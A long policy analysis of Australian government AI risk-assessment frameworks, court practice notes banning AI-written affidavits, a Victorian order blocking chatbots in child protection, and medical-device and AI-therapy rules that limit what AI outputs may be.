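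*Building trust in government AI*, by CSIRO, the national science agency that helped to develop the method, divides the risks that go into the score into intrinsic risks and design risks. Intrinsic risks come from the task itself, whoever or whatever performs it, and depend on its purpose, whether harm would be irreversible and how vulnerable the affected people are. Design risks come from choices such as how much autonomy the system has, how sensitive its data are and whether people can get a mistake corrected. They also include "decision directness", which presumably means how directly an output leads to a decision.

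The workbook then applies several layers of logic. It treats some areas as high-risk by default, including those that inherently involve health, safety or fundamental rights. It also checks for dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data with no means of redress. Another layer is meant to catch high risks the others may have missed, and a cumulative score provides a comparison with their results. There is also a list of 32 critical uses, such as health diagnosis.

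This scoring gives an agency a reason to narrow a system's outputs in some cases but not in others. Suppose a licensing office wants AI to process applications for market stalls. A tool that drafts a recommendation for an official should score lower on autonomy and directness than one that grants or refuses the licence, so the office might choose the first tool to avoid a referral. In health diagnosis, limiting the system to recommendations probably wouldn't avoid a referral, because the task is on the critical list whether the system makes a diagnosis or only suggests one. This difference is sensible because it prevents an agency from avoiding review of its most dangerous projects just by having a person sign off on the output.

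CSIRO tested the workbook's logic on more than 2,400 use cases and reports that it consistently identified the high-risk ones. Twenty of these were reference cases with known risk levels, drawn from real NSW projects, the examples in the EU AI Act and documented incidents. The test is good evidence that the workbook sorts projects much as its designers intended, but it did not measure whether projects became safer after being sorted.

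### What a high rating does to a public chatbot

The state's example of a high-risk use is a public chatbot that helps people apply for government services. The NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* explains that the chatbot could collect sensitive personal information and can influence the advice people receive. In 2022 the state had rated public-facing chatbots midrange. Most public chatbots gave scripted answers then, so a higher rating for newer ones seems reasonable.

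The change is smaller in practice than the labels suggest. In 2022, a chatbot that remained at midrange after the agency's countermeasures already had to go to review. The main difference is that an agency can no longer avoid review by judging its own countermeasures sufficient. Older chatbots may also keep their old ratings. iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* reports that existing systems need no new assessment if their scope, risk and features haven't changed greatly.

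The second reason for the high rating concerns the chatbot's output, which raises the question of whether the rating limits what the chatbot may say. Suppose it helps people apply for an energy rebate, and someone asks whether they earn too much to qualify. The chatbot could state the income limit, say that they probably qualify, or say that an application isn't worth the trouble. If that last answer is wrong, the person misses out on the rebate, and the agency won't find out because it never receives an application.

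The high rating triggers a privacy impact assessment, cybersecurity and legal reviews, and accessibility requirements. The privacy assessment covers what happens to the person's income details, the cybersecurity review covers whether an attacker could get at them, and the accessibility requirements help people with disabilities use the chatbot. Only the legal review is likely to cover the chatbot's answer. A lawyer might warn that the agency could be responsible for bad advice and recommend that the chatbot give only the published rules. The agency might then add a filter like the one in GOV.UK Chat. But another lawyer might accept a disclaimer instead, and the agency would still have met the requirement for a legal review.

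The chatbot also goes to the AI Review Committee, which combines independent experts with senior officials, according to Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee*. Its chair is Edward Santow, a former Australian Human Rights Commissioner, and its members include the state's chief digital officer and an assistant police commissioner. The committee is well placed to notice that a rebate chatbot should not discourage applicants, but it can't require the agency to act. Agencies must refer uses rated high or critical risk, but as in 2022, the committee's advice is not binding and agencies keep "full decision-making authority and accountability".

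The state's acceptable-use rules are more likely to set firm limits than the risk score. *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy* (Gliddon, 2026) reports that a new policy replaced the AI Ethics Policy in August 2026 and set mandatory acceptable-use rules for agencies and their staff. The 2022 commitment against unilateral decisions had cited the old policy. Acceptable-use rules can forbid an output, which a score can't do, but they normally apply at every risk level.

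### Queensland's full assessment

Queensland has a similar process, but its form is longer and produces no automatic score. The Queensland Government's *Artificial intelligence governance policy* (2026) requires departments and many statutory bodies to prepare a Foundational AI Risk Assessment (FAIRA), or an agreed equivalent, when they evaluate an AI system.

The Queensland Government's *Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment framework* (2024) contains the full assessment form. A team that includes technical, policy and operational experts describes the system's components, then its benefits and risks under Australia's eight AI ethics principles. The last part of the form lists possible controls, including limits on how users can interact with a system, but the team does not have to adopt any particular one. The agency decides how to handle the risks through its ordinary risk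 management process.

Several questions on the form concern outputs. The team must explain whether the system can turn decisions into actions, and whether a person intervenes when it does. It must also state whether the system sends output to external sources before a person has checked it. The form requires "explanation and justification" if it does, and a description of the team's review process if it doesn't. A team can therefore send out unchecked output as long as it gives reasons, and the form sets no standard for those reasons.

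One question goes further and bars an agency from letting the output of a system that depends on human oversight and control feed directly into "independent action of effect that is regulated by the law". The wording is obscure, but it seems to mean that a system that is safe only because people check it must not feed straight into a legal consequence that nobody checks. Suppose a tool reads medical reports for a driver licensing office, and the office relies on staff to catch its mistakes. Under this rule, the office could not connect the tool to a program that suspends licences automatically.

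This rule limits what a system may output, but it is easy to overlook because it appears in the guidance to question 4.7 of a long form. It applies to systems that depend on human oversight, so as worded it does not cover a system that an agency has designed to run without any, even though such a system would need the protection more. Answers to other questions on the form would reveal the system's autonomy, but those questions require only a description and do not impose a limit.

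### The light route and what it excludes

In August 2026 Queensland added a shorter form, FAIRA LITE, for trials and other early experiments. LITE stands for uses that are limited, informed and tested and that exclude high risk. The Queensland Government's *Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment* (2026) gives the example of a three-month, $30,000 trial in which four trained staff use a tool to simplify the language of government documents.

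An agency can use the short form only if it answers "no" to ten questions. A "yes" or even a "maybe" sends the project to the full FAIRA. Some of the questions concern the setting, such as health or law enforcement, or the effect on human rights and jobs. Others concern the output and what happens to it. The light route is closed to a system that:

- decides government matters with nobody overseeing it
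- carries out decisions without a person stepping in
- sends output elsewhere before a person has checked it, even to another team in the same department
- faces the public.

These exclusions don't track harm very closely. The full FAIRA mentions a chatbot that helps the public find information about the state's plants and animals. It can't take the light route because it is public-facing, although a mistake about a parrot's habitat will rarely hurt anyone. The exclusions work more like a simple test of whether an output might reach someone before an official has seen it. For a short form, a simple test with some false positives is probably better than a subtle one that busy staff misread.

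A project that fails the test can still go ahead after further review. The agency must complete the full assessment, and for automated decisions and actions the form also tells it to work through the Commonwealth Ombudsman's checklist, involve lawyers and subject experts, consult the people affected and seek an external review. A department that wanted to try out a chatbot that refuses claims by itself would therefore face weeks of extra work and difficult questions, but the short form has no rule against letting the chatbot refuse claims.

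The short form has one flat prohibition. A system that exposes data to people who have no authority to see them is "unacceptable under any circumstances", even in a trial. This rule limits outputs by their content and recipient, and it applies equally to all experiments, whatever their risk.

### What the Queensland auditors found

The effect of these forms depends on whether agencies complete them. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence*, which reached the state parliament on September 24, 2025, judged the framework well designed but found serious weaknesses in its use. The department in charge of the policy knew little about which AI systems agencies were running, because its standard reporting process did not capture them. A year after the policy took effect, the Department of Transport and Main Roads had not completed a full ethical risk assessment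 of either of the two systems the auditors examined there.

One system looks for drivers who are holding a phone or not wearing a seatbelt. In 2024 it made 208.4 million assessments of roadside photographs and passed about 2.7 million to people at the company that runs it. Staff at the state's revenue office then check possible offences again before anyone receives a fine. The AI can clear a driver by itself but can't issue a fine. This limit follows the stakes, since only a wrong fine would cost the driver money, and it might cost a good deal.

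The other system, QChat, is a general assistant for public servants that recorded 383,000 conversations between February 2024 and June 2025. QChat refuses some requests, such as those for help with weapons, misinformation or harassment. These refusals come from Microsoft's safety measures in the underlying model and from instructions that the policy department added. Agencies can add their own instructions, but the transport department had not. It also had access to a dashboard on how its staff used QChat but was not using it to monitor them. The auditors warned that users can get around the built-in safeguards with carefully worded prompts, so monitoring and training also matter.

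Both systems had output limits even though neither had been through the full ethical assessment. The limits came from the design of the fines process and from the makers of the chatbot. The department's work on privacy and security risks before the policy existed may also have helped. These two cases suggest that limits on output can have little to do with the formal assessment. A full assessment might still have strengthened the limits, for example by leading the department to configure QChat for its own work.

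The agencies agreed to all the recommendations the auditors addressed to them. One was to develop guidance on simpler assessments for lower-risk systems, after some agencies complained that the FAIRA was too complex for such systems. FAIRA LITE followed eleven months later.

### Other states and the federal government

Western Australia's process resembles the 2022 version in NSW. The WA Government (2025) requires agencies to assess their own projects, have an accountable executive approve the result and submit it for a central AI register. Projects go to an advisory board if they still carry medium or high risks after controls, cost more than $5 million, draw on a certain state fund or belong to a high-risk category. The board's advice is not binding, and an agency may proceed while the board is still reviewing its project, so a chatbot could be in use before the board advises restricting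 its answers.

Western Australia limits the use of outputs in one case. Agencies can experiment with AI without an assessment if they keep to a contained test environment, use no personal or sensitive data, keep the data on local servers or tenancies in Australia and use no external AI software. The outputs must also not inform government operations, policy advice, services or decisions. For example, an official can generate draft benefit decisions in the test environment but can't send or rely on them. As with FAIRA LITE, this limit is a condition for skipping the assessment, so it doesn't apply to agencies that complete one.

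Victoria Police has an AI ethics framework for its own operations, which Queensland's FAIRA cites as an example of sector-specific rules. The firmest limits in Victoria and NSW have come from a privacy regulator's order in a Victorian child protection case and the NSW courts' own rules on generative AI, rather than from project assessment.

The federal government has adopted the committee model for its own agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced an AI Review Committee on June 22, 2026. According to the Australian Government's *About the AI Review Committee*, the committee gives non-binding advice on uses that remain high-risk after controls, and on others that agencies consider highly sensitive, novel or complex. It can also examine how an agency responded to a serious AI incident. Like the state frameworks, the committee covers the government's own use of AI, not private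 companies' products. CSIRO lists a separate federal proposal for ten "mandatory guardrails", along with the EU AI Act, among the sources for the NSW scoring method.

These schemes are similar because they share a model. The NSW Government's *New AI framework upholds safe use of transformative technology* describes the state's safeguards as the foundation for a national model that the federal, state and territory governments agreed to. The model has spread along with its central compromise, which is that agencies make the decisions with advice from experts.

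### The case for grading projects

The best argument for these frameworks is that they focus effort on the riskiest projects. If every spelling tool needed 40 hours of assessment, agencies would either give up useful software or stop taking the assessments seriously. In NSW the initial assessment of a low-risk project now takes about 15 minutes, and experts can spend their time on projects that could cause someone to lose a home or a pension. CSIRO found that the old process had overstretched the experts by involving them too early and too often.

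The frameworks also adapt more easily than a list of regulated uses. A state health agency's chatbot that answers questions about antidepressants might not match any use in Annex III of the EU AI Act. It would still need an assessment in NSW, where its health purpose would probably make it high-risk by default. The state can also revise a workbook much faster than the EU can amend a law. In October 2025, NSW published a guide that helps agencies decide when a person must intervene in the work of AI agents, which plan and act by themselves.

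The committee's lack of binding power has some merit. An agency that must answer for a project has a reason to think hard about it, and that reason might weaken if the committee made the decision. Advice can also be more precise than a general rule. The committee might advise a housing agency to stop its chatbot from assessing eligibility, but raise no objection to a fisheries agency's chatbot explaining exactly who needs a licence. A rule against chatbots giving any advice would needlessly deprive people of the fisheries chatbot's useful answers.

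### An assessed system can still say anything

The main weakness is that an agency can complete every mandatory step without deciding what its system may not produce. CSIRO deliberately excluded questions about whether an agency has used particular safeguards from the 16 opening questions, because it wanted to assess the underlying risks, keep the tool flexible and avoid duplicating other reviews. The later questions can suggest treatments for the risks the agency identifies. But an agency can complete the opening assessment without stating whether anything would stop its chatbot from advising people not to apply.

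This matters more for language models than for the systems that most of the 2022 scale was written for. A description of a red light camera also describes its outputs fairly completely, because the camera produces the same kind of output every day, but a chatbot's output depends on what people ask. NSW requires a new assessment when a system's features, data, purpose or decision context change. If an agency approves a chatbot to help people fill in forms and the public starts asking it who qualifies, the chatbot would move from giving information to making recommendations without anyone deciding that it should. The agency could easily conclude that none of the things that require a new assessment has changed.

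A small addition to the forms would fix part of this. Agencies could state which types of output a system may produce, test whether it produces only those, and repeat the assessment if it doesn't. Agencies using Queensland's FAIRA already describe a system's outputs, so the extra work would be mostly testing. An agency could still choose a dangerous output, but the choice would be explicit and the committee could object to it specifically.

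For the most serious uses, a state could go further and copy the Canadian rule that a person must make the final decision. The rule could cover only refusals and other adverse decisions, much as Queensland's cameras can clear drivers but not fine them. That would address the usual complaint that fixed rules block harmless automation too. A state could still approve an energy rebate automatically, for example, which helps the applicant and saves an official's time.

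## Courts and public bodies that forbid named outputs

Some courts and regulators forbid particular AI outputs outright, whereas an AI review committee can only advise an agency to restrict its chatbot. The case for such bans is strongest where mistakes are serious and the setting is well defined. Nobody could list every dangerous sentence a chatbot might write, but a court deals with fairly few types of document, each with a name, a settled purpose and a person who answers for it. A judge can therefore forbid AI-written affidavits in one line, and most lawyers will know what it covers.

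The Supreme Court of New South Wales took this approach in Practice Note SC Gen 23, a set of instructions for everyone who runs a case there. The current text, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025), took effect on February 3, 2025.

| Document | Purpose in a case | Rule on generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Affidavit, witness statement or character reference | Gives a person's own evidence | AI must not generate or rephrase the content |
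| Expert report | Gives a specialist's opinion and reasoning | The expert needs the court's permission first |
| Written submissions | Argue from the evidence and the law | The author may use AI but must verify every reference |
| Chronologies, indexes and summaries | Help lawyers prepare | Lawyers may use AI freely, apart from confidentiality rules |

### What the court forbids, document by document

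Suppose a family sues the maker of a heater after a house fire, and a neighbour who saw the smoke gives an affidavit, a written statement on oath. The neighbour may not use ChatGPT to write it or to make a hesitant account sound firmer. The ban covers using generative AI to alter, embellish, strengthen, dilute or rephrase the evidence, and the affidavit must state that nobody used it in these ways. The family's lawyer may still use AI for work that is "merely preparatory", which would presumably include listing questions to ask the neighbour. In exceptional cases, the court can permit AI for documents attached to an affidavit.

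A fire engineer who gives expert evidence needs the court's permission before using AI to draft any part of the report. The application must name the program and its version, explain the benefit and identify the documents the engineer wants to feed into it. If the court agrees, the engineer must disclose which parts of the report drew on AI and must normally attach a record of the prompts and settings. The court's examples of such uses include analysing sound or video, searching very large data sets and running statistics. In professional negligence cases and some work injury claims, a party instead asks at the first directions hearing for permission to rely on an expert report prepared with AI.

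The family's barrister may draft the written argument with AI but must confirm in the document itself that every case, statute and reference to the evidence exists, is accurate and is relevant. AI may help with this check but may not do all of it.

Lawyers may use AI to prepare chronologies, witness lists and briefs, and to review or summarise documents. The note does not apply to software that only corrects spelling or grammar, transcribes or translates, or to dedicated legal research tools. A separate rule limits what lawyers may enter into an AI system. For example, they may enter material under a suppression order only if the platform keeps it confidential, uses it for that case alone and does not train a model on it.

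### Tiers that the court does not call tiers

The court's rules work much like risk tiers, though the court never calls them that. The limits get stricter as documents move from a lawyer's working papers towards the evidence a judge uses to find the facts. A wrong time in the neighbour's affidavit could decide who pays for the house, while the same mistake in a private chronology may waste an hour.

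The weight of the evidence doesn't explain every rule. Character references often carry little weight, yet the full ban on using AI applies to them, while an expert can use AI in a report that decides the case, as long as the court gives permission. The source of the evidence probably matters too. When a neighbour gives evidence about a fire, the court wants the neighbour's own memory, which software can't supply, whereas an engineer may have good reason to rely on software. Some errors are also easier to catch than others. The other side can find an invented citation in minutes, but if software changes the neighbour's "smoke" to "thick black smoke", nobody can look up the original wording.

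These tiers depend on the type of document, not on what the parties stand to lose. An affidavit about a small debt gets the same treatment as one about a multimillion-dollar fraud. Canada's directive on automated decisions, by contrast, is based mainly on how badly a decision could affect someone, and the form of the document matters little.

### Bell's reply to critics

The first version of the note, from November 2024, drew complaints. One, in a commentary on Mondaq (2024), a site for legal articles, was that the court exempted software that builds chronologies but not software that reviews documents, though both carry the same risks to accuracy and confidentiality. According to *‘Not a substitute’* (Neilson, 2024), most of the controversy arose because the court also restricted closed systems, which some law firms had paid to build to keep client information private.

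Andrew Bell, the state's Chief Justice, answered the critics at a briefing on December 2, 2024. He mainly wanted to keep invented references, and what he called "laziness", out of court. He also argued that lawyers must bring independent minds and moral commitment to their work, and that the human element in justice was fundamental enough to justify caution. He feared that closed systems might leak information from one case into another, but was "open to persuasion" if a firm could keep each case's data separate.

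The court then accepted both complaints. The January 2025 version lets lawyers review documents with AI and lets them use closed platforms for restricted material on roughly the conditions Bell had described. In its notice of the changes, the NSW Supreme Court (2025) thanked the profession for its contribution. The revision took about two months.

Bell's worry about invented references supports the duty to verify submissions, but it is a weaker reason for the ban on using AI for affidavits. The argument about the human element is a stronger reason for that ban, although solicitors have long drafted affidavits and suggested words to witnesses, so affidavits were rarely pure memory even before AI. But a solicitor owes duties to the court and can ask the witness whether a word is right.

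The ban is probably hardest on people without a lawyer, especially those who struggle with written English. They are allowed to use a tool that only corrects grammar, but a chatbot asked to fix grammar will often rephrase sentences too, so they could break the rule without noticing.

### From one court to most of the state

The court's announcement also said that parts of the note would enter the state's civil procedure rules on February 3, 2025. In those rules, the restriction on witness statements covered rephrasing, but the one on affidavits at first referred only to generating content, so a lawyer could have argued that it allowed a chatbot to polish an affidavit. The Uniform Rules Committee's *Uniform Civil Procedure (Amendment No 106) Rule 2025* (2025) added the same list of forbidden changes to the affidavit rule on August 8, 2025.

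Other courts in the state adopted the note instead of writing their own. The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopted it from February 3, 2025. The Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* (2025) did the same for all proceedings from January 12, 2026. Both courts also accept in advance any amendments by the Supreme Court. The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of court guidance from June 9, 2026, shows that four more courts and tribunals in the state have adopted the note.

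The rules may change again. In *Use of Generative AI* (Bell, 2025), the Chief Justice invited lawyers to comment on the note by December 18, 2025. The review was still open when the UNSW centre updated its list in June 2026.

### A court that relies on responsibility

The Supreme Court of Victoria puts more weight on the responsibility of the person who files a document. Under the practice note it issued in May 2026, lawyers may be sanctioned for citing AI output they have not verified (Carolino, 2026, *Victoria Supreme Court issues practice note and judicial guidelines on AI use*). Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia’s Supreme Court of Victoria* reports that the court allows supportive uses of AI but keeps generative AI out of judicial decision-making. This limit on judges is the clearest in Victoria, whereas the strictest rule in the NSW note applies to witness evidence.

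Responsibility has some advantages over a ban. It applies to any document and any tool, and nobody has to decide where correcting a sentence ends and rephrasing it begins. But a sanction comes after the mistake has reached the court, and a professional penalty has little effect on someone without a lawyer. Responsibility also works better for citations than for testimony, because a lawyer can check a citation but not a witness's memory.

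### What went wrong in a child protection report

The strongest evidence for a ban comes from a case in Victoria, Australia. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, which enforces privacy law, describes it in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024). In about September 2023, a child protection worker used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court. The report was meant to help the court decide whether a young child needed protection from parents charged with sexual offences.

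The report recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but later listed the same doll as a strength of the parents because they had provided "age-appropriate toys". The worker's team manager reviewed and signed the report without catching this. About a week later, on the day of a further hearing, a lawyer for the department noticed the strange language, and the department withdrew the report. The error did not change the outcome for the child.

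The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year, and found signs of ChatGPT in documents from 100 of them. None of these documents seemed to have distorted the assessment of risk as badly as the first report. The true number of cases could be higher or lower than 100. The signs included American spelling, flowery praise and odd terminology, and the reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether these showed AI use or just poor work. They could also have missed documents that a worker had edited well.

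Nearly 900 of the department's roughly 7,000 employees visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. The department could see the visits but not what anyone typed. When it asked these employees how they used such tools, ten replied. The department accepted that it had breached privacy law but called the case an isolated incident, which is hard to reconcile with the 100 other cases.

### An order to block tools

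In September 2024 the regulator ordered the department to forbid child protection staff from using these tools for official work and to block 15 named products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, from November 5, 2024, to November 5, 2026. The department also had to look for similar tools and block them, and to stop these staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot. Failure to comply would have been a criminal offence.

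The regulator singled out child protection because it judged the possible harm there "too great to be managed by policy and guidance alone", and left the rest of the department with ordinary guidance. Its order blocked tools, which is broader than banning one kind of document, so a worker could no longer use ChatGPT to draft a court report or to reword an invitation to a staff meeting. The blocked tools included Grammarly, a writing assistant, although the NSW court exempts software that merely corrects grammar.

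The regulator had good reasons for the broader remedy. A ban on AI-written court reports would have been nearly impossible to enforce while the department could not see what staff typed. It also would not have protected the family's privacy, because the worker had already disclosed their details to OpenAI by entering them into ChatGPT. But the block did not cover AI features in common search engines, and it could not stop staff from using personal phones.

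The blocking requirements were due to end on November 5, 2026, and have probably lapsed. The department could have asked for them to be lifted early by showing that it had better controls. OVIC's page on the case mentions no variation or renewal, but OVIC last updated it in September 2024. The instruction to staff not to use the tools had no end date, and the department may have kept the blocks by choice. The privacy duties behind the order remain in force. OVIC's guidance *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (June 2026) still cites the case and warns that typing personal information into a public tool may breach the law.

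### A former US rule on intelligence reports

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) prohibited US agencies from producing and distributing intelligence reports "based solely on AI outputs" without sufficient warnings to the reader. This was closer to a labelling duty than a ban, because an agency could still distribute a report that no analyst had worked on if it included those warnings. The framework also classed the use of AI as the sole means of producing finished intelligence analysis as "high-impact", which brought process duties such as risk assessment, realistic testing and human oversight. Officials could waive these duties for up to a year at a time.

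The same framework set a firmer limit for immigration, where AI could not make the final determination of a person's status. The milder rule for intelligence was therefore deliberate, perhaps because an intelligence report only informs a decision, whereas a ruling on immigration status is itself a decision.

Neither rule still applies. A president or chief justice can issue such a rule quickly, and a successor can remove it as quickly. President Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, rescinded the Biden memorandum on which the framework rested, along with its "associated guidance". It ordered a new governance policy within 90 days but contains no rule on AI-only intelligence reports. The privacy group EPIC criticised the change in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

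### Rules that bind the user

All of these rules bind the people who use AI, not the companies that make it. ChatGPT can still write an affidavit for anyone who asks. Other bans on named outputs, such as the EU's ban on intimate images and some bans on AI therapy, do apply to providers. Binding the user makes sense for court documents because the user knows whether a paragraph about a house fire is for an affidavit, an insurance claim or a novel, and the provider can't easily tell.

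The weakness of the NSW court's strictest rule is that it applies to the documents in which AI is hardest to detect. Anyone can check a citation, but a fluent affidavit may come from ChatGPT, a good solicitor or an articulate neighbour. The signs that revealed AI use in the child protection reports came from a 2023 chatbot, and newer models probably leave fewer. The compulsory statement that AI did not write the affidavit helps, because a person who lies about it lies on oath. It helps less when the witness doesn't know what software the lawyer used.

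Penalties can deter people even when detection is patchy. Lawyers who broke the NSW rules could face contempt of court and lose the evidence, as Neilson reported at the time of Bell's briefing. Tasmania's Supreme Court issued guidelines in October 2026, and lawyers who ignore them risk disciplinary proceedings and personal costs orders, according to *Tasmania Supreme Court releases guidelines for generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026). Yet *Blame the chatbot* (Neilson, 2026) describes AI misuse as a fixture of Australian courtrooms and disciplinary investigations. That could mean that the rules fail to deter, or that courts have become better at catching offenders. Invented citations probably make up a large share of known cases because they are so easy to find, so the number of known cases is weak evidence of how often AI is misused in affidavits.

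Each of these rules also works because it fits a particular setting, and it doesn't apply outside that setting. The Victorian order covered one group of staff in one department. The NSW note applied in other courts only as each one adopted it, and a lawyer who works in both Sydney and Melbourne has to follow two approaches. *‘Lack of uniformity’* (Neilson, 2026) reports that a Federal Court judge has complained of a "lack of uniformity" in how well members of courts and tribunals understand AI and when to use it.

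The gap is widest outside the courts. Before suing anyone, the family with the burnt house will probably claim on its insurance, and the neighbour may write to the insurer about the fire. The practice note would not apply to that letter, so ChatGPT could draft all of it. If the claim later went to court, the neighbour would have to write the affidavit from memory.

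## Medical, therapy and financial rules limit the kind of advice

The law has long restricted who may give certain kinds of advice. Anyone may explain what melanoma is, but in most countries only a doctor may diagnose it in a patient. Medicine, therapy and finance already have rules that separate information from advice, so AI law could use the same distinctions instead of inventing its own.

Medical device rules grade software by its output and by the severity of the illness, but a high grade mostly leads to more scrutiny rather than a ban. Several US states forbid AI therapy outright, whether the user is mildly stressed or suicidal.

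### A matrix for medical software

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, has the most developed risk scale. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) covers software that has a medical purpose and is not part of a hardware device. The scale rates this software by the role its information plays in a health decision and the seriousness of the patient's condition.

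| Patient's condition | Software informs | Software drives | Software treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-serious | I | I | II |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Critical | II | III | IV |

Category IV has the highest impact. Software "treats or diagnoses" if someone will act on its output immediately or soon, or if it delivers treatment through a connected device. It "drives" management if it guides the next test or treatment, for example by sorting patients by urgency. It "informs" if it sets out options or gathers background without prompting action soon. These columns roughly match the scale from information through recommendation to decision and action.

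A condition is critical if an accurate or timely response is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. Serious conditions progress at a moderate pace and are often curable. The user usually has time to notice a mistake. Non-serious conditions develop slowly and need only minor treatment.

Software for the same disease can fall into different categories depending on its output. Software that examines a photograph of a mole and reports that the mole is malignant belongs in category IV, because it diagnoses a disease that can kill. Software that only tracks the mole's growth, to add to the other evidence a dermatologist uses, belongs in category III. The forum gives almost exactly these two examples. Software that just lists the standard treatments for melanoma falls into category II under the matrix.

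The severity of the disease can offset the type of output, so the matrix can place a diagnosis of a minor condition in the same category as background information about a deadly one. Software that diagnoses mild acne, for example, would presumably be in category II, alongside the list of melanoma treatments.

The forum also counts a serious condition as critical if lay people use the software without support from a specialist. An app that diagnoses a serious illness would therefore move from category III to IV if patients used it alone. The forum's own examples are less strict. It assigns category II to a calculator that helps diabetic patients work out their insulin doses, presumably because it assumes a doctor supervises them.

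The forum warns that its categories are not a regulatory classification, and they have no legal consequences of their own. IMDRF (2025) builds on them with advice on linking a product's features to its risks. National laws set the legal consequences, usually by requiring evidence and an outside review before sale. A product's output helps to determine its risk tier, as it does for benefits chatbots in the EU, but the tier doesn't ban that output. A company may sell software that diagnoses melanoma, for example, if it satisfies the regulator.

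### How US software stays outside device law

In the United States, a company can avoid device regulation altogether by keeping its software's output narrow. Congress decided in 2016 that some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps health professionals make choices about patients, is not a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the test in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on January 29, 2026 to replace a version only three weeks old. The software must meet all four criteria:

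- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
- It supports or offers recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional does not mainly rely on the software.

The software that examines moles fails the first criterion whatever its output, because a photograph used for a medical purpose counts as a medical image. The output matters much more for software that works from written records. A ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat meets the third criterion, but an instruction to give a specific one does not, because it directs the doctor's judgment instead of supporting it.

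The FDA has relaxed its position on software that gives a single answer instead of a list of options. Its 2022 guidance classed such software as a device, which gave companies a reason to add poor suggestions to a good one. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) reports that the agency has removed that language. The agency now says it will not enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The blog calls the change "a bit confusing" because a specific directive still fails the criterion. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version had argued that some of its conditions had no basis in the statute.

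The FDA is less lenient when the stakes are higher. Software may predict a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking history and a blood test without FDA oversight, but it counts as a device if it predicts trouble in the next 24 hours. Software may also recommend conservative care or seeing a surgeon for chronic back pain, but it becomes a device if the pain is acute and follows an accident. The FDA reasons that a doctor in a hurry can't properly review a recommendation and is more likely to follow it blindly.

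These rules come close to a limit on outputs that tightens with risk. But they apply only to companies that want to avoid device regulation, much like the EU AI Act's exemption for narrow tasks. A company that accepts regulation may seek permission to sell the 24-hour prediction.

Whether a recommendation is regulated can also depend on who receives it. Software that suggests an antibiotic to a doctor may not be regulated, but software that suggests it to a patient or caregiver meets the definition of a device. The FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk products for patients, so not every such app needs approval. Treating doctors and patients differently is sensible because a patient usually can't check the reasoning behind the suggestion.

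### European and Australian device classes

Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the class of medical software depends more on the harm it could cause. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious decline in health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or an irreversible decline. Software that monitors the body is in class IIa or IIb, and all other medical software is in class I.

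The text of Rule 11 hardly distinguishes software that diagnoses from software that gives a doctor one piece of evidence. EU guidance restores the distinction by mapping the IMDRF matrix onto the risk classes. Software that diagnoses melanoma would be in class III, while software that only supplements the dermatologist's evidence could be in class IIb.

These classes also largely determine whether medical software is high-risk under the AI Act. An AI system that is itself a regulated product is high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale. Software in class IIa or above generally needs this assessment, so most AI that falls under Rule 11 will be subject to the AI Act's process duties, once they apply, as well as the device rules. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the device rules and their link to the AI Act, so the details may change. As in the United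 States, a company can avoid many of these requirements by limiting what its software does. For example, an app that stores photographs of moles and sends them to a dermatologist, without analysing them, is generally not a medical device.

APACMed (2025), a trade association for medical technology companies, counts Australia among the Asia-Pacific markets that have moved closer to international practice. Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), has applied specific classes to medical software since 2021. Software that itself diagnoses a condition that could kill without urgent treatment is in class III. Software that gives a health professional information for making the same diagnosis is one class lower.

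Australia also exempts some decision support software from registration, on conditions similar to the American ones. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, may only support recommendations to health professionals and must not replace their judgment. The company must still notify the TGA and meet basic safety requirements. The TGA applies similar reasoning to AI scribes, which take notes during appointments. A scribe that only records what the doctor and patient said is not a medical device, but one that suggests a diagnosis the doctor never mentioned may well be. A software update that adds such suggestions could therefore turn a scribe into a medical device.

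### What AI may not do in therapy

Medical device rules suit software that reads scans better than they suit a chatbot that comforts someone after a divorce. In 2025, three US states passed laws specifically about AI and mental health.

| State | AI services for the public | What licensed professionals may use AI for | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | No therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | Administrative and supplementary support | $10,000 per violation |
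| Nevada | No systems specifically programmed to provide care, and no claims to provide it | Administrative support | $15,000 per violation, or professional discipline |
| Utah | Allowed, with rules on disclosure, privacy and advertising | The chatbot rules do not address this | $2,500 per violation |

Illinois has the most detailed limits. The governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* on August 1, 2025, and it took effect immediately. A licensed professional may not allow AI to:

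- make independent therapeutic decisions
- interact directly with clients in therapeutic communication
- generate treatment plans or recommendations unless the professional reviews and approves them
- detect emotions or mental states.

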